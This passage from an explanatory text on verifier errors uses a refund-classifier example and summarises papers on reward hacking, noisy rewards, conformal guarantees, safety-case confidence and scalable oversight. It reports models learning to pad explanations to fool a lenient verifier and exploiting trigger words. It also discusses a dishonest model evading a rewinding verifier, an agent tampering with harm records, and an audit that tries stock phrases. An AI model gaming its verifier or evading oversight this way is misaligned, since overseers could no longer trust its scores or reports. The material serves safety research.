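To find out which errors matter, researchers need the true score of every output during training, and they rarely have it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can calculate this score. A language model reads a security policy that has allowed or blocked an AI agent's tool call, and explains the decision in a few sentences. The policy uses ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to check them all.

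The program can therefore find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. Such a reason is a set of facts that settles the decision whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed. If the shop rejects an ordinary return because the customer bought the item 45 days ago, that fact is sufficient by itself, so the reason does not include the customer's polite tone.

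An explanation's true score combines precision and recall. Precision $P$ is the share of the cited facts that belong to some minimal reason. Recall $R$ is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites. The score is $2PR/(P+R)$, before any penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. One explanation from the experiment cited eight facts, three of which belonged to a minimal reason. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its score was 0.55.

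Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged the exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every output, but the training software had no access to those scores. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on 96 test cases.

In the table, selection error is the chance that a verifier prefers the truly worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Bias is how far above or below the true score a verifier's scores are on average. Two figures in the last column are from runs with different random seeds.

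| Verifier | Selection error | Bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited facts suffice, ignoring extra ones | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
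| Misreads each feature with probability 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Training with the verifier that ignored extra facts led the model to pad its explanations. The model went from citing about 5 or 6 facts to about 8, because an explanation that cites nearly everything always includes a sufficient reason. The verifier gave a perfect 1.00 to the explanation whose true score was 0.55. Training with the recall-only verifier also led to padding. Word counts did not rise, so a monitor based on answer length would have missed the padding.

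The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every explanation full marks. Training depends on differences between scores, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier with a missing rule did little or no harm, although its errors followed a fixed pattern. It gave many explanations the wrong score but still ranked most of them correctly.

Heavy random noise did about as much total damage as the verifier that rewarded padding. But at a 15% misreading rate, at least one of the ten features is wrong in about 80% of explanations, since $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$. To compare the verifiers fairly, Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied selection error $s$ by $u$, the share of steps in which the scores differed at all:

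$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \cdot s \cdot u$$

Damage is the true score lost relative to training with the exact verifier. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low, so the same amount of misranking did 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier scored too high. Random errors point in different directions, so much of their effect cancels out, whereas a verifier that always rewards padding pushes the model the same way at every step. Its scores also hide the damage, since they averaged 0.940 on the test cases when the true score was 0.667. The noisy verifiers gave scores below the true ones.

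The team repeated the padding experiment with different software, a second model and other settings. The verifier that ignored extra facts did damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the gap. The ratio between generous and strict verifiers was 3.2, with an uncertainty range from 1.0 to 10.5. These experiments support the direction of the effect but not its size, and they cover only small models and one kind of task.

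The noise results also depended on the training software. With an earlier version that did not limit the size of each update, the true score of the run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083.

### When training tolerates a noisy verifier

According to several papers from 2025 and 2026, a model can learn well from a verifier that is often wrong. Their results are consistent with the padding experiment once we account for the kind of error.

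The theory is in Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?* They assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of a false acceptance and every right answer the same chance of a false rejection. The outcome then depends on one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

If $J$ is positive, right answers get more reward than wrong ones on average, so the model keeps improving and errors only slow it down. At $J = 0$ the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. A verifier with 20% false acceptances and 30% false rejections has $J = 0.5$, so the model should still learn. The theory also requires the model to sometimes get the answer right before training starts.

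Experiments with random errors mostly agree. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, a Qwen model's score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs. For each problem, with probability $p$, they reversed the test results of all the model's attempts. Up to $p = 20\%$, the average final score was within one percentage point of the score from training without errors, although the uncertainty ranges allow for larger losses. Training compares attempts at the same problem, so reversing all their results reverses every comparison. The average learning signal is therefore $1 - 2p$ times its normal strength, or 60% at $p = 20\%$. When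 they instead reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, because this distorted the comparisons within a problem.

The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper is broader than its experiments support. They drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no fixed weakness to learn, and they say they haven't established robustness to persistent biases. When they used a small language model as the verifier, the scores it gave rose while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell.

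*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed weaknesses in verifiers, using arithmetic problems. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model lost its ability to do the task and learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model's reasoning stayed mostly correct and it only stopped improving too early. The outcome depended on whether answers containing the trigger word were usually worse or better than average at the start of training.

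The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. One verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value, and the model's progress stalled. When Egashira and colleagues removed half of these false acceptances, leaving only those on one side of the correct value, the model did worse because it learned to err in that direction. Even an extreme pattern of false rejections was less harmful. A verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning until one model switched to Chinese.

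In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), an agent wrote safety rules for itself from warnings about dangerous actions. When half of the safe actions also triggered warnings, its safety score fell by 15% on average and by 59% in the worst of five environments. This offers some reassurance about false alarms, but every dangerous action still triggered a warning, so the experiment gives no evidence about missed dangers.

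The claim that training tolerates errors thus holds if the errors are random, $J$ is well above zero, and the training software is stable. The claim also applies only to learning. If the shop uses the same verifier to approve refunds, it pays out a refund for each false acceptance, however well the agent has learned.

### Training under a learned safety limit

Some developers train a model to stay within a limit as well as to score highly. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate human judgements of how helpful and how harmful answers were. From these they trained a reward model $R$ and a cost model $C$, whose output is above zero for a harmful answer. Training then looks for a model that solves

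$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's answers. The software subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight. It raises the weight while the average cost is above zero and lowers it when the average falls below.

The constraint limits an average, so it allows individual harmful answers. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is exactly zero. It also limits only the learned cost. If $C^*$ is the true cost, then

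$$\mathbb{E}[C^*] = \mathbb{E}[C] + \mathbb{E}[C^* - C]$$

Training controls the first term on the right. The second term is the cost model's average error on the trained model's own answers, and training favours answers that the cost model scores low. An error rate measured on ordinary answers doesn't bound this error, for the same reason that Gao and colleagues' proxy scores stopped tracking the gold scores. "Safe" here means safe according to the cost model, on average, on prompts like those in training. The gate's daily limit of £2,000 is a much cruder constraint, but it holds every day, not just on average.

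### Conformal prediction and its averages

Suppose the classifier gives each request a probability of being authorised, and the shop wants to be right 95% of the time. For requests that nobody has optimised, the shop can turn these scores into a guaranteed error rate using conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s.

1. The panel labels 999 requests that played no part in training.
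2. For each one, the shop calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A large value means a bad mistake.
3. It sorts these values and takes the 950th smallest, say 0.8.
4. For a new request, it keeps every label whose value is at most 0.8, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.2.
5. If only "authorised" remains, the gate pays. If only "unauthorised" remains, it refuses. If both remain, a member of staff decides.

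The labels kept include the correct one at least 95% of the time. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 999, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This holds even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier sends more requests to staff.

But the 95% is an average over all requests, and it can conceal a group for which the method does badly:

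| Requests | Number | Correct label kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 9,000 | 8,910 | 99% |
| Damage claims | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The shop would get the wrong answer on 410 of the 1,000 damage claims, and the guarantee would still hold.

Errors can be split even more unevenly between honest and dishonest requests. If 95% of requests are authorised, a system that always answers "authorised" achieves 95% coverage but pays every fraudulent claim. The shop should set the gate's threshold using only unauthorised requests. With 999 of them, it can pay only requests that score above the tenth-highest. A new unauthorised request then gets through with probability at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

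The shop can repeat this for each group, but it has to choose the groups in advance, and a 1% limit needs at least 99 unauthorised requests in each group. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2021) proved that no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data. The 1% is also an average over the samples the shop might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that is too low.

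All of this assumes that new requests resemble the labelled ones. That assumption fails if an agent has learned what the classifier accepts, or if customers later send different kinds of requests.

### Auditing the refund classifier

The shop should audit the classifier before connecting it to the gate or using its answers to train an agent. The audit combines ordinary testing, the checks that Gupta and Joshi recommend, and the comparison of pairs that Arunkumar and colleagues used.

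1. **Fix the version.** Record the classifier, its threshold and the code that prepares each request. Gupta and Joshi cite two configurations of one maths-checking library that disagreed on 49.9% of answers that were all equivalent to the correct one.
2. **Collect unauthorised requests.** A random sample contains too few, so add known frauds and invented ones. The panel judges each request without seeing the classifier's answer. If the classifier accepts none of 300 unauthorised requests, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate for such requests is below about 1%, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.
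3. **Count both kinds of error by group.** Useful groups include the type of claim, the order value, the number of photographs and the length of the message.
4. **Compare pairs.** Write two versions of a claim, one with better evidence and the other with more irrelevant detail. Record how often the classifier prefers the weaker claim, and whether it tends to score claims too high.
5. **Attack a copy.** Give staff and the refund agent a test copy and ask them to get unauthorised claims accepted. Include empty messages and stock phrases. If the shop plans to train the agent on the classifier's answers, do a short training run and have the panel judge the agent's claims from its start and its end.
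6. **Set the threshold, then test again.** Use new requests for the second test, because a threshold will look better than it is on the requests that determined it.

The results might look like this, with invented figures and an upper limit at 95% confidence for each group:

| Unauthorised requests | Tested | Accepted | Rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
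| Damage claims from past customers | 300 | 6 | 2% | 3.9% |
| Damage claims that the agent wrote after training | 300 | 48 | 16% | about 20% |

Combining the rows would give a false acceptance rate of 5.4%, which doesn't match the rate for any of the three groups. If the trained agent will write the damage claims, the shop should plan for the rate in the last row. That rate is high enough that the shop would do better to send those claims to staff.

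## Calculating what the guarantee is worth when the oracle errs

The shop's guarantee was that the gate pays no unauthorised refund. Once the shop has measured the classifier's errors, it can calculate how often the gate will pay one anyway. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds in a year and 10% of them are unauthorised. The classifier has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 5%.

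| Requests | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Authorised | 9,000 | 8,550 | 450 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,560 | 1,440 |

The gate pays 8,560 refunds, of which 10, or about 0.12%, are unauthorised. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year with no false acceptances is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so the original guarantee is almost certainly false.

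In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is unauthorised, $a$ is the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate, then

$$P(\text{unauthorised} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

The share of paid refunds that are unauthorised depends on the customers as well as the classifier. If half of all requests were unauthorised, the share would be about 1% with the same classifier. If unauthorised requests stayed at 10% of the total but 16% of them passed, the rate for the trained agent's damage claims in the audit, the share would be about 1.8%.

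### Retries and correlated errors

A customer whose claim fails can try again. If the classifier's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that an unauthorised claim passes at least once in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

But errors on repeated attempts are rarely independent. Most classifiers give the same answer whenever they receive the same request, so the chance that at least one of 100 identical attempts succeeds is still 1%.

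Partial correlation gives something in between. Suppose 90% of unauthorised claims have a 0.1% chance of passing on each attempt, while the other 10% come with unusually convincing photographs and have a 9.1% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts is now about 19%:

$$0.9\,(1 - 0.999^{100}) + 0.1\,(1 - 0.909^{100}) \approx 0.19$$

A fraudster who varies the claim's wording systematically can have a better than 63% chance of success. Suppose the possible wordings fall into 100 kinds, each making up 1% of the total, and the classifier accepts any claim that uses one particular kind. A fraudster who tries all 100 kinds is certain to get a claim accepted.

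If the shop knows only that each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes could be anything from 1% to 100%. The shop can always get an upper limit by adding the chances up. If each attempt passes with probability $a$, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts passes is at most $n \times a$, however the errors are correlated. If the shop allows three attempts per order, the limit is 3%. The 1% must hold for every attempt, though, including those that a customer rewrites after a rejection.

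The guarantee's worth also depends on whether errors are correlated across customers. A classifier with one exploitable flaw might make no false acceptances for years and then a hundred in a week, after somebody describes the trick online. An average of 10 a year is a poor guide to that week, so the shop relies on the daily limit of £2,000 for protection.

### Adding the doubt about the assumptions

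These figures still take the rest of the shop's contract for granted, such as accurate order records and a single payment route. Let $F$ be a failure and let $A$ mean that every assumption holds. The probability of failure splits into two parts:

$$P(F) = P(F \mid A)\,P(A) + P(F \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Neither $P(A)$ nor $P(F \mid \neg A)$ can be more than 1, so

$$P(F) \le P(F \mid A) + P(\neg A)$$

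Suppose an engineer proves that a payment system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of overpaying this year if its oracle is sound, and is 99% sure that it is. The overall chance of overpaying is then at most $0.000001 + 0.01$, or about 1%. Tightening the proven figure to one in a billion would leave this bound at about 1%, but it would fall to about 0.5% if the engineer could halve the doubt about the oracle.

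The 1% is an upper limit on the risk, because it is calculated as if an unsound oracle always led to failure. If an unsound oracle led to an overpayment only 5% of the time, the risk would be about 0.05%, but the engineer would need separate evidence for the 5%.

Doubts about several assumptions add up in the same way. If the shop is 99% sure of each of the six assumptions in its contract, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system would not make cyberattacks significantly more dangerous. This part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, and they doubted that anyone could reach this for claims about the future. A complete argument would have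 many more components.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derived a slightly tighter bound for an expert who has doubt $x$ that a system's failure rate is below $y$. In the worst case that fits this belief, the rate is exactly $y$ with probability $1 - x$, and the system always fails with probability $x$. The chance of failure on the next use is therefore at most

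$$x + y - xy$$

To claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in this way, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing, but the rate an expert can claim improves quickly as the system runs without failure. An expert who starts out 99% confident that the rate is below 0.05% can claim a rate no better than about 1.05%. After 50 uses without failure the figure is 0.057%, and after 1,000 it is 0.0504%. It never falls below 0.05%, because the expert has not said how likely any lower rate is. The calculation also needs its own oracle, because someone has to notice every failure.

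When a component's reliability is hard to prove, it is sometimes easier to show that the system can tolerate a less reliable one. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the simpler backup system. Extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure.

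### "Probing the Improbable"

The argument matters most when the claimed risk is tiny and the possible harm enormous. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers an expert report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of a catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then the total probability is

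$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The correction hardly affects ordinary risks, such as a classifier's 1% error rate, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. But it can be far larger than a claimed risk of one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues support the one-in-a-thousand figure with an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher. They accept that rates differ between fields, and biomedical retractions are only weak evidence about arguments in physics or computer science.

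They distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces more heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

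A machine-checked proof removes almost all the risk of a calculation error, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the theory or model is wrong. A false belief about the refund classifier would be an error in the model.

Ord and colleagues' main example is particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, which is far greater than the estimated risk.

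The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the argument's reassuring conclusion was probably true despite the flaw.

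For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues calculated what an acceptable risk would require. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then

$$P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}) \le \frac{1000}{6.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low number. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on the collider's safety analysis mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk. No argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

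### Objections and replies

When an argument's risk estimate is one in a billion, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the total risk, because almost any other estimate is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, such doubt could lower the risk as easily as raise it.

Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the one-in-a-billion report should be taken at face value, the right estimate would still be about one in ten million.

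Critics can also say that the probabilities are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that people who manage risks often have only rough expert judgements and must still choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to use rough numbers, but not to report them to three decimal places.

The weakest point in the calculation is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flawed safety argument leaves people with whatever they had reason to believe without it, so a flaw doesn't by itself make disaster likely. Few physicists, for example, would have expected a collider to destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what value to use for this probability, which weakens their conclusion about the Large Hadron Collider more than their general point. The refund agent's case is much less reassuring, because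 if the classifier is unsound, people have a financial reason to look for its flaws.

### When a second argument helps

Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces doubt even if it cannot remove it, because both arguments would have to fail. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If both of these arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would still show that dangerous black holes do not form.

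Software arguments are harder to keep independent. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an expert who has both a proof that a program meets its specification and a long series of tests without failure. The specification may be wrong, and so may the oracle that judges the tests. In one example, the proof alone and the tests alone each left a 12% doubt that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Together they left a 4.5% doubt, whereas multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%.

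In another example, the expert thought that a wrong specification would often come with a wrong test oracle. The doubt was 12% with the proof alone, 7.4% with the tests alone, and still 6.2% with both. The shop would be in this position if the same manager wrote the refund rules and labelled the test cases, because one misunderstanding would make both wrong.

Littlewood and Wright also found, by numerical search, a case in which a test run with no failures reduced confidence. An expert was 99.6% sure that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, but expected it to be high enough to cause about seven failures in 17,921 tests. When the tests showed none, the expert's confidence in the system fell to 67%, because the most likely explanation was now that the test oracle was missing failures. The probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether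 real experts hold beliefs like these. Still, a shop that expected some false acceptances and found none has reason to check its panel before trusting the result.

### Confidence in the data and risk in use

The 1% false acceptance rate itself comes from a sample, and an unlucky sample could make a poor classifier look good. A careful statistical guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. If $D$ is the data the shop collects, the guarantee has the form

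$$P_D\big(P(\text{failure in use} \mid D) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The inner probability is over future requests, and $\epsilon$ limits the risk on each one. The outer probability is over the collected data, and $\delta$ limits the chance that the sample was misleading. Conformal prediction in its basic form averages over both, so its 1% guarantee could hold even if an unlucky sample pushed the risk above 1%.

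The audit used 300 unauthorised requests to support a limit of about 1%. The exact minimum is 299, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n$ is no more than 5%:

$$0.99^{298} \approx 0.05004 \qquad 0.99^{299} \approx 0.04954$$

So 299 independent trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Stronger claims need many more trials.

| Failure rate below | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
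|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this classifier meets the limit. Suppose the shop tries out 100 classifiers, of which 95 have a false acceptance rate of 1.1% and five have a rate of 0.1%. About 3.5 of the 95 will pass the test by luck, along with about 3.7 of the five, so nearly half of the classifiers that pass are worse than the limit. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record, which describes how reliable the forecasting method is and is separate from the forecast.

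The calculation must also count every trial the shop ran. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on safety arguments, gives an example from nuclear software in which the analyst has to state that the tests passed in succession and that nobody observed any other failures. If the shop sees one false acceptance and keeps testing, it needs 473 trials in total, with no second false acceptance, to support the same 1% limit.

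Finally, a trial reveals a failure only if somebody recognises it. Suppose the shop's panel overlooks one in five false acceptances, at random. Then 299 trials with no noticed failures show only that the rate of *noticed* failures is below 1%, and the true rate could be as high as 1.25%. If the same photographs fool both the panel and the classifier, the panel may notice none of the failures. More trials will not help in that case, or if future requests differ from those in the test.

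### Proofs that tolerate wrong answers

The calculations so far take a theorem that leaves out the oracle's errors and correct for them afterwards. Some recent theorems include the errors in their statements. These theorems concern long computations that consult an oracle many times, such as an AI model checking hundreds of pages of company records against the law, where every step depends on a human judgement. A person verifying the result cannot feasibly repeat all of those judgements.

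In a proposal called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, but one of them is assumed to be honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed how to use one untrusted model instead if the computation is robust. A computation is $\epsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Some such condition is necessary, because if the output could depend on every answer, the verifier would have to check them all.

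Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people are the oracle. People make mistakes, so a result that one wrong answer could overturn would not mean much.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made the method much faster. If we ignore the encoding that keeps messages short, the faster version works as follows.

1. The model runs the computation and fixes a record of every answer it claims to have received from the oracle.
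2. The model proves that these answers lead to the output it reports. This step does not involve the oracle, so existing proof methods can handle it.
3. The verifier picks some of the recorded answers at random and puts the same questions to the real oracle.
4. If any answer differs, the verifier rejects the result.

If the output is wrong, robustness implies that more than a share $\epsilon$ of the recorded answers must be false. The chance that $t$ random checks miss all of them is at most

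$$(1 - \epsilon)^t$$

With $\epsilon = 1\%$, 299 checks reduce this chance to 5%, by the same arithmetic as for the clean trials. With $\epsilon = 10\%$, 29 checks are enough, whether the computation made a thousand oracle queries or a billion.

A dishonest model might adapt its later replies to the verifier's earlier questions. To prevent this, the verifier saves a snapshot of the model and restores it before each question, so that no reply can depend on earlier questions. The guarantee then holds even against a model with unlimited computing power, and it needs no unproved cryptographic assumptions. But it fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore, which is hard to rule out for an AI agent with access to files or the internet.

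Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that uses only six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on up to 67 million sets of pixels and took a majority vote. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle answers regardless of the number of sets, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. With the largest number of sets, the verifier took about an eighth as long as repeating the computation, while the model that supplied the proof took about 60 times as long as the computation.

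The test shows that the method runs, but the task was easy. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the vote was not close, and they point out that a verifier could estimate a simple majority by sampling, without any proof. The method becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, a case they did not test.

Robustness is also an assumption that has to be justified. Suppose the shop will stop selling a coat if its panel finds more than half of 10,000 damage claims genuine. If 65% are genuine, it would take 1,500 changed verdicts to change the decision, but if 51% are genuine, it would take only 100. The shop doesn't know which case applies until it has most of the verdicts, or a good sample of them.

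The theorem also defines correctness by the oracle's answers. The decision is still right if the panel is wrong about fewer claims than the decision can tolerate, but if the panel is wrong about more, the verifier may confirm a bad decision and still be correct by the theorem's standard.

A single refund is not robust, because it depends on one answer from the classifier. Chen and colleagues suggest adding robustness by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If the shop used five classifiers, each with an independent 1% false acceptance rate, a majority would wrongly accept about one in 100,000 unauthorised requests. If all five err on the same requests, for example because the same doctored photographs fool them, the rate is still 1%.

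### Bounding harm with a Bayesian oracle

Robustness limits how many of the oracle's answers can be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) deals with an oracle that is unsure how the world works. The oracle considers many theories, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. It gives each theory a starting weight, called the prior, and updates it as data arrive to get the posterior.

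Bengio and colleagues use the most pessimistic theory among those that are still plausible. To decide which are plausible, they rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of itself and all those ranked above it. They don't average the theories' predictions because that can be dangerous if the true theory is in the minority. Trusting the most pessimistic theory of all would be safe, but would block almost everything.

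Suppose the shop's oracle has three theories about a proposed refund.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the refund is unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is honest. | 90% | 0.1% |
| The customer is mistaken about the rules. | 9% | 2% |
| A known fraud ring is behind the claim. | 1% | 40% |

The average risk is about 0.7%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the oracle keeps the first two theories and drops the third, because 1% is less than a twentieth of the total. The highest risk among the remaining theories is 2%. With $\alpha = 0.004$, it keeps all three, and the highest risk is 40%.

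Let $p$ be the prior weight of the true theory. By the theorem, if $\alpha < \delta p$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true risk of harm never exceeds the highest risk among the plausible theories, for any action.

The proof uses the fact that data are rarely strong evidence against the theory that generated them. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta p$ is at most $\delta$. While the posterior is at least $\delta p$, it exceeds $\alpha$, so the true theory stays on the list and the maximum includes its prediction.

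If the true theory started with a weight of 10% and the shop wants $\delta = 5\%$, then $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. The shop therefore has to use the 40% figure and refuse the refund, even though the average risk is below 1%. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 would be more convenient, but the guarantee would then hold only for $\delta$ above 50%.

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list with a weight above zero. If fraudsters have invented a method that none of the three theories describes, $p = 0$ and no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Even when the true theory is on the list, the shop does not know which theory is true, so it needs a lower limit on $p$ that it can defend. With thousands of theories, that limit could be tiny, and the oracle would keep nearly every pessimistic theory. The shop must also add its doubt about whether the list is complete to $\delta$, just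 as doubt about whether the checker was sound was added to the one-in-a-million risk.

Bengio and colleagues tested their rule in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward was too high. The true theory was always one of the 1,024 on the list, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. Explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was close to 1, where the rule blocked few actions. When $\alpha$ was large, the rule usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions, although it overestimated the risk of most others.

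The bound applies to one action at a time, so the risk accumulates over repeated actions, as it does with retries. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. A shop that accepts a small risk on every refund still has to decide how many refunds to pay at that risk.

Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before the bound could protect a real system. Calculating the posterior exactly takes too much computation, so a neural network would have to estimate it, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. The records of harm may also be wrong. "The refund was unauthorised" and "the shop recorded the refund as unauthorised" predict the same data until someone tampers with the records, after which the second theory fits the data better. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories on the list up to that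 point. If tampering also counts as harm under the true theory, the oracle can try to block the first attempt.

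## Detecting when an assumption stops holding

The shop's contract and its measured error rates describe the system on the day of its release. After that, an assumption can fail in four ways:

- The inputs change. Customers start to send AI-generated photographs of damage, which the classifier never met in testing.
- Someone reuses a component elsewhere. The shop installs the same classifier in its furniture department, where staff judge damage differently.
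- Someone updates part of the trusted base. The classifier's supplier replaces the model but keeps the name.
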